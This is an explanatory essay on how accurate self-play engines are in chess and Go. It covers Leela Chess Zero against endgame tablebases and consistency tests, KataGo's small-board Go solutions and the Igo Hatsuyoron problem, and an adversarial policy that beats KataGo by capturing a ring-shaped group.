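An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, together with its game-theoretic value. A computer builds one by starting from the checkmates and working backwards, as in the definition of $v^*$. Free tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

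Suppose White has a king on g6 and a queen on a7, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. Qg7 is checkmate. Qf7 is stalemate, and so a draw, because Black is not in check but has no legal move. A tablebase lists the position as won and Qf7 as a move that turns the win into a draw.

Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. This standard is lenient because an engine could preserve a win on every move without getting closer to checkmate, until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. They left this problem for later work.

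The test used two networks from Leela's T60 training run, a strong one with a self-play rating of 3062 and a weak one from early in the run, rated 1717. It covered nine types of endgame and included every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. For each network, the researchers compared the move that had the highest prior to the move Leela chose after 400 simulations.

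With three pieces on the board, the strong network made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with it. The four-piece endgames were harder:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, strong network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
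| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Of these 20.6 million positions, the strong network was wrong in about one in 430 without search and one in 29,000 with it. The weak network was wrong in about one in 10 without search and one in 125 with it, so even with search it made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network alone. Self-play had therefore brought the network much closer to the exact answers.

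The rates apply to an even sample of all possible positions, including many that no sensible game would reach, so they don't measure how often Leela goes wrong in real games. Haque and colleagues don't mention whether the project used tablebases to correct the results of its training games. If it did, some of this accuracy came from the tablebases instead of self-play.

### Mistakes that search did not repair

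Search fixed all the raw network's mistakes in positions where the result was close. Haque and colleagues measured closeness by the number of moves to checkmate in won positions, and by the longest checkmate that a wrong move would allow in drawn ones. In queen against rook, all the mistakes that remained with 400 simulations were in the longer endings. This fits the account of training in which corrections spread backwards from finished games.

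The raw network also made more mistakes at distances that are rare in the tablebase, possibly because such positions were also rare in Leela's training games. The researchers did not count how often they occurred there.

Search can correct some errors in the prior. In one position, Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws, but the prior slightly favours Qa1, by 0.107 to 0.097. The value network rates the position at 0.35 after Qg1 and 0.01 after Qa1, so the search switches to Qg1 after a few simulations.

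In a second position, the king can win by going to d3 or d5, while c3 only draws:

| Move | Prior | Value network's evaluation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Kd3 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Kd5 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1 |

Here both parts of the network favour the wrong move. The search relies on the same value network for later positions, and Kc3 kept the highest average value for about 6,000 simulations. Leela switched to a winning move only at about 12,000 simulations.

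Search can even make the choice worse. In a third position, the prior correctly ranked the winning pawn move d4 just ahead of Kb3, which only draws, but the value network rated the position after Kb3 higher. Leela played Kb3 after 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200, the search tree became deep enough to confirm that d4 wins, and the move's average value jumped. Leela played d4 from 2,700 simulations onward.

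These delays also matter for training. The April 2024 run used 600 simulations per move, and a search that long would have favoured the wrong move in both of the king-move examples. The next network would then have learned to prefer those wrong moves too, unless the results of similar games corrected the error.

In the endgames that Haque and colleagues examined, a longer search eventually found the right move, but searching long enough isn't always practical. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of them on a single capture. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports other failures, in positions where the right move depends on parity. In the opening, the search is even less likely to reach a finished game, so Leela might not be able to search long enough to correct an error in its value network.

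*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to some five-piece endgames and included Stockfish 15.1. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.3% of won positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, compared with 1.5% and 1.7% for Stockfish. Leela did worst with a bishop and knight against a pawn, making mistakes in about 3.4% of won positions and 3.6% of drawn ones.

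Some of Leela's mistakes look strange to a human player. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Leela's network failed to keep the win in 1.1% of winning positions, and White was attacking the pawn in half of the positions the network misplayed. In pawn against pawn, Sadmine and colleagues found an error rate about four times as high as Haque and colleagues did. The higher rate is not evidence that Leela got worse, because Sadmine and colleagues aimed for engines rated about 2850 and so probably used a weaker network.

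### Contradictions without an oracle

No tablebase covers the middlegame, but some pairs of positions must have the same value, whatever it is. If an engine evaluates one at +0.6 and the other at 0, at least one evaluation is off by 0.3 or more, and nobody needs to know the true value to see it. Fluri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in four ways:

- **Rotations and reflections.** Without pawns or castling, chess has no forward direction, so turning or reflecting the board can't change the value.
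- **Swapped colours.** If White and Black exchange their pieces and the turn to move, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- **Recommended moves.** The engine's evaluation should stay about the same after the move it considers best.

The tested network, T807785, used 400 simulations to evaluate each position on Leela's scale from −1 to +1. The pawnless positions were artificial, with eight pieces each, and the others came from master games.

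| Test | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | by more than 0.25 | by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes extreme. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

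The four rates are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, the researchers took the largest difference among several versions of each board, so every position had more chances to fail. Positions with eight pieces and no pawns are also rare in real games, and a network gets little training on positions it seldom plays. The rate for swapped colours may be low because the two positions gave the network almost identical inputs. That would be the case if T807785 received the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, as the networks of Monroe and colleagues do.

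More search reduced the contradictions. On the recommended-move test, the share of differences above 0.05 fell from 53.9% with one simulation to 19.5% with 400 and 6.5% with 3,200. The researchers also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 simulations, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. An engine's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what an opponent could find by searching for its weak points.

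A contradiction proves that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, but not which one, or that the engine would choose a bad move. Passing the tests proves much less, because an engine that evaluated every position at 0, including won and lost ones, would pass all four. If Leela misjudged the French Defence, it could make the same mistake with the colours swapped, and no contradiction would appear. Rotating the board can't expose the mistake either, because openings have pawns and castling rights, so a rotated position can have a different value.

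In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had reported many such contradictions in Stockfish. They found far fewer with deeper searches and realistic positions, and concluded that the method is not yet effective at finding faults in Stockfish. Leela also improved with longer searches. But if Stockfish misjudged both positions in the same way, there would be no contradiction, so the result doesn't show that its evaluations are correct.

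### Newer networks

Research on Leela's transformers has focused on their strength and inner workings. Monroe and colleagues gave networks 10,000 chess puzzles to solve without search. The transformer solved 93.5% by playing the move with the highest prior, while the convolutional network solved 82.1%. Because the puzzles have known solutions, this is some evidence that the transformer plays more accurately, but it doesn't replace a tablebase test, which covers every position of a given type.

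The transformers still make mistakes that more knowledge might not prevent. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on a smaller Leela transformer, the middle layers identified strong moves that the final output then ranked lower. In such cases the network has the information it needs but doesn't use it to choose the move.

### Stockfish's training on Leela's evaluations

When Leela and Stockfish recommend the same opening, it is tempting to count this as two separate opinions. AlphaZero and the hand-written Stockfish 8 did have separate origins. In August 2020, Stockfish gained a small neural network for evaluating positions. Its developers soon began to train that network on Leela's data:

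- In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish was now using a network trained on the project's data. A developers' note that NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) reproduces says that they checked the training against data from T60, the run that Haque and colleagues tested.
- For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions that Stockfish had evaluated.
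- For version 18, the Stockfish team reported a training process that could use over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data.
- For version 19, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

Stockfish also dropped its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, as Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy*.

Suppose two engines each have a 90% chance of correctly judging whether an opening move is sound. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of moves, and 98.8% of those shared judgments are correct. If one engine copies the other, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time, so the second engine adds no evidence.

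Stockfish is a partly independent check on Leela. Its network learns to reproduce Leela's evaluations, but it uses a different search, alpha-beta, which can examine hundreds of millions of positions per second on the fastest machines. When that search finds a checkmate or a forced win of material, it provides a real check on Leela. In a quiet opening position, where no line reaches a clear result, Stockfish's verdict depends more on the evaluation it learned from Leela. If the two engines agree there, that should count as little more than one opinion, though a disagreement is still informative.

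The date of a comparison therefore matters. Kramnik's remark that modern engines evaluate most Berlin endgames as equal dates from 2020, before Stockfish's developers announced their use of Leela's data. If Leela and Stockfish 19 both evaluated these endgames as equal today, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement between two separately trained engines could be.

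## KataGo and the human solutions of small-board Go

A 7 × 7 Go board has 49 intersections, compared with 361 on a full-size board, few enough for people to try to work out perfect play by hand. Strong players claimed to have done so in 1989, concluding that Black, who moves first, finishes 9 points ahead, and other solvers agreed for the next thirty years. In 2020, KataGo confirmed the 9 points under one way of counting the score but found only 8 under another. It had not trained on the human solutions, so we can compare how people and a self-play program independently answered the same question.

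### Score, ownership and built-in Go knowledge

KataGo learns through AlphaZero's loop of search and self-play, starting from random moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a 19-day run on up to 28 graphics processors, which produced 4.2 million games. KataGo then won 60% to 64% of its games against ELF OpenGo, after training with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

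Part of the saving comes from more detailed feedback. AlphaZero's value network learns from one number per game. If it misjudges a single corner and loses by half a point, the result doesn't show which part of the board was to blame. KataGo's network therefore also predicts the final score and the owner of every point on the board. The ownership part of its loss is

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

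where $b$ is the width of the board, $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ owns point $l$ at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, and $\hat{o}$ is the network's prediction. If the network expected to own a corner and lost it, the large errors are in that corner. The rules decide both the score and the ownership, so these targets add no human opinion about good play.

AlphaZero's network had to learn which stones were in danger. KataGo's network receives some of this information as input: the number of empty points next to each stone or connected group when there are three or fewer, the stones that a ladder can capture, and the areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent plays there. A program can compute these inputs from the rules, but someone who knew Go chose them. KataGo therefore can't show that a program can discover ladders through self-play,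 as AlphaGo Zero eventually did.

Wu tested each addition by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. Without the ownership and score targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Without the Go-specific inputs and some shortcuts for ending games, it took 1.55 times as long. KataGo could evidently still learn when either group was removed, but two days are too short to tell whether it would evaluate particular openings the same way after full training.

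KataGo also tests unlikely moves more thoroughly than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's root noise can bring such a move into the search, but a good move can look bad on its first visit and never get a second. KataGo guarantees every root move that it has tried at least $\sqrt{2PN}$ visits, where $P$ is the move's prior after the noise and $N$ is the total number of visits. A move with a prior of 0.01 in a search of 600 visits therefore gets at least three or four. Unless the move turns out well, KataGo removes the extra visits before it trains on the search. AlphaZero's network learned to reproduce such visits.

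### Training from human positions

Later versions of KataGo made limited use of human games. The third main training run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. According to the project's own history, the run used no outside data for the first 117 days, and in the last 40 days the project experimented with positions from elsewhere.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that about 5% to 10% of the training data involved positions from human games and other outside sources. Some served as starting positions for self-play. Others came with a hint, a move that might be unexpectedly good, which the search had to examine more closely. KataGo still played all the games itself, so a human move could enter its repertoire only by doing well in search and self-play.

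One purpose was to fix how KataGo played Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated joseki that arises from the 3-3 invasion. *Flying dagger tesujis*, a forum post about the joseki's tactics, reports that some of its lines are blind spots for engines trained without such help. KataGo had learned the 3-3 invasion from self-play, but not everything that can follow it.

The extra positions did not make KataGo stronger against itself. Its largest network had an Elo rating of 1687 after 117 days and 1690 after 145, and the project warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play. The rating later rose to 1919, mostly because the project reduced the learning rate. These ratings are a poor test of the extra positions' effect, though, because they come from games between versions of KataGo, which would rarely play into the positions that the outside data covered.

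The public training run, which continues from the 2020 networks, also uses outside positions. The KataGo project says these aren't necessary for top-level play, but help mildly against some opponents and noticeably when people analyse their own games. If a recent KataGo network's moves match a human joseki, we can't treat the match as fully independent. The 2019 runs and the first 117 days of the third run don't have this problem.

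### Nine points or eight

Go has two main scoring methods. Under area scoring, which Chinese rules use, players count their stones on the board and the empty points they surround. Under Japanese rules, they count the surrounded points and the stones they have captured. The two results usually differ by at most one point, depending on who plays last.

On a 7 × 7 board, area scoring distinguishes fewer winning margins than Japanese rules do. If each of the 49 points belongs to one side or the other, the margin must be odd, so Black can win by 7, 9 or 11, but not by 8. An 8-point win for Black under Japanese rules normally becomes a 9-point win under area scoring, because Black also gets the last neutral point, while a 9-point win stays at 9.

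The best-known human solution is by the Chinese professional Li Zhe. *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) summarised it for a mailing list of Go programmers. Li concluded that Black wins by 9 points on the 7x7 board under Japanese rules, that each of the first three moves has only one correct choice, and that the first seven moves lead to five main solutions. A game is weakly solved if someone has an algorithm that secures the best result against every possible reply. Other members of the list pointed out that Li apparently had no such algorithm, only a very thorough human analysis done with computer help.

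In April 2020, KataGo's author David Wu, posting as lightvector in *Perfect komi on 7x7 Go, Japanese rules*, tried a recent network on the empty 7 × 7 board. He adjusted the komi, the points White receives for moving second, until the predicted winner changed. Each search used about 200,000 simulations.

| Scoring | Komi | Black's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 8.5 | 95% |
| Area | 9.5 | 5% |
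| Japanese | 7.5 | 94% |
| Japanese | 8.5 | 11% |

Under area scoring, Black can win with a komi of 8.5 but not 9.5, so the fair komi is 9, as the human solvers had found. Under Japanese rules, the winner changes between 7.5 and 8.5, so the fair komi is 8.

### A cut inside Black's territory

White gains the extra point with a move that looks like a wasted stone. If we letter the columns A to G from the left and number the rows from the bottom, the game begins as follows:

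1. Black takes the centre, D4.
2. White plays D5, directly above.
3. Black plays E5.
4. White plays C4.
5. Black extends to D3.
6. White connects at C5.
7. Black extends to E6.
8. White extends to C3.
9. Black blocks at C2.
10. White plays B2.
11. Black connects at D2.
12. White cuts at E4.

With X for Black and O for White, the position is now:

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . X . .
5  . . O O X . .
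4  . . O X O . .
3  . . O X . . .
2  . O X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

Without the cut, the two most valuable places left at move 12 would be D6 at the top and B1 at the bottom. If White takes D6, Black takes B1 and threatens to cut off the white stone on B2. White can continue at the top with E7, but the threat there is too small, so Black ignores it and captures B2. In White's best attempt along these lines, Black wins by 11 points.

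The stone on E4 separates Black's two groups. Suppose Black captures it, starting with F4. White adds stones on E3 and F3, which Black surrounds by playing E2 and F2. White has lost three stones, but they make a later cut at F5 possible. White plays D6 and E7 at the top as before, and Black again captures B2. White then plays F5, leaving Black's stones on E5 and E6 with a single empty point next to them. To save them, Black has to capture the three white stones, which gives White time to take the upper right corner, and Black wins by only 4 points.

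Black's best reply is therefore to play D6 immediately instead of capturing. This lets White pull the cutting stone out to F4 and starts a very complicated fight. lightvector could explain why capturing fails but described the tactics of this fight as far beyond his understanding. In KataGo's analysis, the fight ends with Black ahead by 8 points under Japanese rules and 9 under area scoring.

The cut also changes the value of an earlier move. White's connection on move 6 is poor if White has nothing better than D6 on move 12, and most human solvers had rejected it. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) compares it with the alternatives on the same move:

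| White's sixth move | Black's lead, area scoring | Black's lead, Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| The connection | 9 | 8 |
| Either of the two moves that human solvers studied most | 9 | 9 |
| A strange-looking cut | 9 | 9 |
| A move with bad shape | 9 | 10 |

If these values are right, all five moves are sound under area scoring, but only the connection is sound under Japanese rules. Li had mentioned the strange-looking cut but left its analysis to the reader, and very few solvers had looked closely at the move with bad shape. "Bad shape" is a judgement from ordinary Go, where stones arranged like this are usually inefficient. On a 7 × 7 board, people can calculate far enough to do without such heuristics, but the heuristics may still have influenced which moves they chose to calculate.

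### A near miss and a forgotten move

In 2011, a program by Chou and colleagues came close to this result. It analysed 7 × 7 Go using a search method called Meta-MCTS and professional advice, and it found the critical moves. But they published results only for area scoring, under which the connection is worth the same as the established moves. They also didn't report who would play last in each line, which would have revealed the extra point.

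The program's play was imperfect too. One of its published diagrams shows Black losing after a supposedly bad fifth move, but according to KataGo's analysis Black could still have won with a different move 11 or 23. Few Go players knew of the paper, and Li may never have seen it.

Area scoring would have caused the same difficulty for self-play. If two moves by White always lead to the same result, a program can't learn from game results to prefer one of them. KataGo had only just added Japanese rules to its training, in the run that began in December 2019.

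The scoring doesn't explain why Li missed the cut. According to a contributor to the forum thread, Li set out to distinguish 8 points from 9 and later accepted 8 as probably correct. In slides for a talk, Lǐ (2023) put a question mark after his own result and credited the AI with a "brilliant Tesuji" (a clever tactical move). He also noted that nobody can yet prove the 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 solutions optimal.

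In another 7 × 7 line, KataGo's best twelfth move for White is a slightly odd diagonal one. Japanese amateurs and professionals had found it before 1990, but some later solvers overlooked it, which made their work less accurate here than the earlier solutions. KataGo found the move again through search, although its developers knew the early solutions and used them to decide which lines to study in depth.

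### Building a book by banning moves

A single search from the empty board can miss a great deal, so the project built opening books for small boards. Each book is a tree of positions with KataGo's evaluation of the moves. The KataGo project describes how the 7 × 7 books grew, over many thousands of rounds:

1. The program selects up to 64 positions in the book that seem most worth expanding.
2. In each one, it searches for the best move that the book doesn't yet contain, treating all the moves already there as illegal. It gives this search about 15,000 visits and adds the chosen move to the book.
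3. It bans the new move too and searches again, with about 7,500 visits, to estimate how good the remaining moves are.

The bans make the search's favourite moves illegal, so it has to visit moves with a low prior that it might otherwise skip. If one of those moves refutes the opponent's play, the search now has a good chance of finding it, and the corrected value can pass back through the book towards the opening.

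The program chooses positions by adding up a penalty for every move leading to them. Moves with a high prior and good results get small penalties, so the book covers the main lines most deeply. The developers also reduced the penalties for many lines that people had published as optimal. Each of the two 7 × 7 books, one for area scoring and one for Japanese rules, also had to cover every position in the other, because a one-point difference can decide who wins.

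The method corrected some serious misjudgements. In one position close to the new solution, KataGo's ordinary search misjudged a line in which White loses a fight at the top but turns the left side into a seki, a standoff where neither player can safely capture the other. White's two surrounded points in the seki count under area scoring, which reduces Black's lead to 7, but not under Japanese rules, where the lead stays at 8. A black move that is sound under Japanese rules therefore loses at fair komi under area scoring.

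The books are still not proofs. Proving that White can hold Black to 8 points would require a good enough white answer to every black move until the end of the game. Proving that Black can get 8 would require the same for Black. The book leaves out almost all possible positions, and its lines stop at positions that KataGo evaluates instead of playing out. If KataGo's evaluation of a critical position is wrong, the error could carry back to the first move. According to lightvector, the largest board with a rigorous solution was still 5 × 6, whose solution Erik van der Werf and Mark Winands had published in 2009.

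### Stable on 7 × 7, less so on larger boards

As the 7 × 7 book became 50 times larger, KataGo's evaluations of the main lines in the first five to seven moves stayed almost exactly the same. Deeper analysis of human lines corrected many side variations but never showed that a rejected move was better than the preferred one.

That is good evidence, particularly because the method deliberately searches for overlooked moves. But the human result had been stable too. Several groups of strong players concluded that Black wins by 9, and all of them missed the same cut. KataGo's book is far more thorough, but a mistake its network makes consistently could also go unnoticed.

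The fair komi for each board, which is also Black's lead with perfect play, currently appears to be:

| Board | Area scoring | Japanese rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 24 | rigorous solution for area scoring |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 3 | human analysis and KataGo |
| 7 × 7 | 9 | 8 | human analysis, corrected by KataGo |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 9 | KataGo |
| 9 × 9 | 7 | 6 | KataGo |

On the 8 × 8 board, White already has several apparently sound replies to Black's first move, four under Japanese rules and six under area scoring. Here the growing book did change some evaluations in the first five to ten moves. One move that KataGo had rated as losing turned out to be tied for best, and another line that had looked like a draw after millions of visits turned out to be a loss. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* also warns that in one especially sharp line, a live search can still give the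 wrong evaluation after millions of simulations.

The 9 × 9 board was harder still. The developers first tried to build a book with their ordinary networks but found the evaluations too unreliable. They then trained a network for about three months on 9 × 9 positions alone. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, these included many positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. KataGo used up to 500,000 visits per search to build the 9 × 9 book.

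KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* lists four first moves for Black that seem to be optimal: the 4-4, 5-5, 4-5 and 3-5 points. The 3-4 point had looked like a fifth until the new network reversed that evaluation. Earlier networks rated it poorly, but an earlier version of the book couldn't refute it even after hundreds of millions of visits. Black survived along one narrow line in which almost every move was forced. In the new network's evaluation, Black still survives in that line, but the network found a different move for White, a simple extension, that seems to win.

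The developers are far from confident that this refutation is final, and the result may even depend on the scoring rules. The refutation did not appear with more visits on the old network, only after the network changed, so making a book larger is a limited way to test it.

In February 2026, the project enlarged the 9 × 9 books by about 70%. According to the forum post *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most opening lines previously evaluated as draws remained draws. Many uncertain evaluations changed, often because a move that had looked nearly as good as the best now appeared to lose. One move instead changed from probably losing to a possible, fragile draw. Some evaluations deep in the book reversed completely, but the post reports no known refutation of a major opening that had been a confident draw.

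### A problem from 1713

The books start from an empty board, so they mostly contain positions that could arise in a sensible game, while composed problems can be much stranger. Many consider the hardest Go problem to be the 120th in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then Japan's leading player, compiled in 1713. Large groups racing to capture one another fill much of the full-sized board, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. People have spent years on the problem and written books about it. Before KataGo, the best human line, though still tentative, gave Black a win by 3 points.

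Ordinary self-play did not prepare engines for this. Writing for Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project, Wu reports that all earlier engines, including KataGo after its 19-day run, missed many of the key moves. The shapes are so unusual that what a network has learned from normal games helps little, and the fights leave no margin for error.

Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors. About 30% of the games were ordinary ones, to keep the network from losing its skill at normal Go. The other 70% were devoted to the problem. One in six of these began at the original position, and the rest began at random later points in human solutions or in lines that KataGo had come to prefer. Wu gave KataGo none of the human evaluations or recommended moves. He continually reset the komi to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so that a single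 point could decide the game.

During the week, KataGo switched between many known human lines. It settled only in the last few days on the guzumi, a very odd-looking move that human analysts had identified as part of the main solution. It then proposed three new moves in the main line, which changed the result from a 3-point win for Black to a 1- or 2-point win for White.

KataGo did not rediscover the guzumi independently of human work. About 58% of the training games began from the later positions, many of which came from human solutions. If some of these already contained the guzumi, KataGo could learn that the resulting position was good without first finding the move. Wu left open whether training only from the original position would have worked. The three new moves are better evidence of what self-play can add, because they differ from the human main line.

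Early human analysis supported the new moves, and *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021)*, a later study of the problem, has White winning by two points. The study also gives an alternative order of moves that KataGo had apparently not explored much in training. About half the games in one series KataGo played from that line contained mistakes, and more simulations did not reliably reduce them. After a week of special training, KataGo was very useful for this problem, but it did not evaluate every variation reliably.

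### KataGo against exact endgame solutions

Near the end of a game, most of the board securely belongs to one player or the other, and the remaining fights may not affect one another. If they don't, an exact solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses such a solver to test KataGo on positions where the right answer is certain.

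The test positions included 22 difficult problems from a textbook on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing a single point loses the game. The test also included versions of these problems with the separate fights more clearly marked off, positions from games that the solver had played perfectly, and simplified parts of one large problem. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move, averaged over five attempts.

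| Positions | Number | Strong network without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, fights marked off | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the textbook problems have only one or two. The textbook problems are also far from typical because, by design, the natural-looking move often loses by the smallest possible margin.

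More search did not solve every problem. As Husna and Müller increased the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's results first improved and then got worse. In one problem, the only winning move is K1. KataGo searched it for a while, but after 25,600 visits almost all its search was going to F11, which loses, and it never evaluated the position as winning for White. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a longer search. KataGo failed on some problems even with more than 200,000 visits. Leela has similar limits in chess. Longer searches corrected some of its endgame mistakes, but Husna and Müller note that Haque and colleagues also found five-piece endgames that were far too hard for even its strongest network with a deep search.

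Husna and Müller also had KataGo play winning positions to the end against the solver, with 500 visits per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the positions from perfectly played games and in all of those from the large problem. Its mistakes were often in simple endgames with long corridors, where several moves have nearly the same value and KataGo tended to make a slightly less valuable capture. Opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo have exposed much larger errors.

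KataGo's winning moves were often not the ones that gained most locally. In 345 positions from the large problem where theory identifies a single best kind of move, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the win but chose the theoretically best move only 73.8% of the time. When a position has many sound moves, KataGo learns little from winning about which one is worth slightly more.

Exact methods can also correct human books. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues checked seven problems, in which one side must save or kill a group of stones, from a dictionary by the champion Cho Chikun. For two of them, the solvers found answers that differ from the book's. In one example, the book gives a single solution, but a second move also works. The neural network that guided the solvers' search could also be badly wrong. In a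 position with a rare pattern of sacrifice and recapture, it gave White a value of 0.99, but the solver later proved that Black wins.

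## A losing error shared by the strongest Go engines

The mistakes that Husna and Müller found in KataGo's endgames are small, often worth a single point. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an error that makes KataGo lose nearly every game against an opponent that novices can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) explains how they trained this opponent and how it wins. Several other top engines make the same error, although separate teams built and trained them.

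### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

In ordinary self-play, both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead kept a finished KataGo network fixed and trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. They used only the attacker's moves as training data.

The attacker learned much as KataGo does, with a network and a tree search. The main difference was that, on KataGo's turns, the search took a move from KataGo's own policy network. The attacker therefore planned against KataGo's likely moves rather than the best ones. This required running KataGo's network on many positions, but not access to its parameters.

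A network with random weights would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early versions of KataGo. They moved it on to later versions whenever it won often enough, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first weakness they found was in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go is over when both players pass. KataGo without search would pass when it seemed far ahead, even though a few of the attacker's stones were still in its territory. Under the computer rules used in training, that territory didn't count until KataGo had captured those stones, so KataGo lost. The attacker won 99.9% of its games this way. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% as much computation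 as KataGo's own training, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### Capturing a ring

The new attacker wins by capturing a group of stones that forms a ring, meaning that it loops around and joins up with itself. The attacker first places a small group of its own and lets KataGo surround it. It then slowly surrounds the stones that did the surrounding. A simplified version of the last stage looks like this, with X for Black, O for White and the rest of the board left out:

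```
7  . O O O O O .
6  O X X X X X O
5  O X O O O X O
4  O X O O O X O
3  O X O . O X O
2  O X X X X X O
1  . O O O O O .
   A B C D E F G
```

D3 is the last empty point next to Black's ring, and also the last one next to the eight white stones inside it. If Black plays there, Black captures the eight stones and the ring is safe. If White plays there, White captures all sixteen stones of the ring.

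A person recognises the danger by comparing the number of moves White needs to fill the empty points next to the ring with the number Black needs to capture the stones inside. If White is about to win that race, Black has to act. The ring shape does not change how the moves are counted.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo, playing Black, estimated its winning chances at over 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have liked Black's position. On move 20, the attacker began the small group that would end up inside KataGo's ring. It started surrounding the ring on move 74 and took more than a hundred moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that the researchers think someone with only a few months' experience might find.

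In games like this, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. KataGo's input includes the number of empty points next to a group only when there are three or fewer, which may be too late to help.

### More search helps, but not enough

The attacker used 600 simulations per move in each of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
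|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The researchers also looked at ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But further training against deeper searches taught the attacker to set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 8.4 moves against KataGo with 10 million visits. In five positions from games where KataGo had used a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

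As with Leela Chess Zero's endgame mistakes, the search relies on the same network that makes the error, so it rarely explores the lines that lead to the capture.

### A champion-beater that loses to novices

A member of the team who was new to Go beat the attacker as both Black and White. The researchers also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice level. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves in these games instead of a person's, which put it at a disadvantage, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

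Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can represent all three results. A match win is also weak evidence that the winner understands Go better, which calls for caution when an engine's victories are the main argument for its openings.

### The same attacker against other engines

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), two engines it had never played. This is the most important result for convergence. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level Wang and colleagues estimate is already superhuman.

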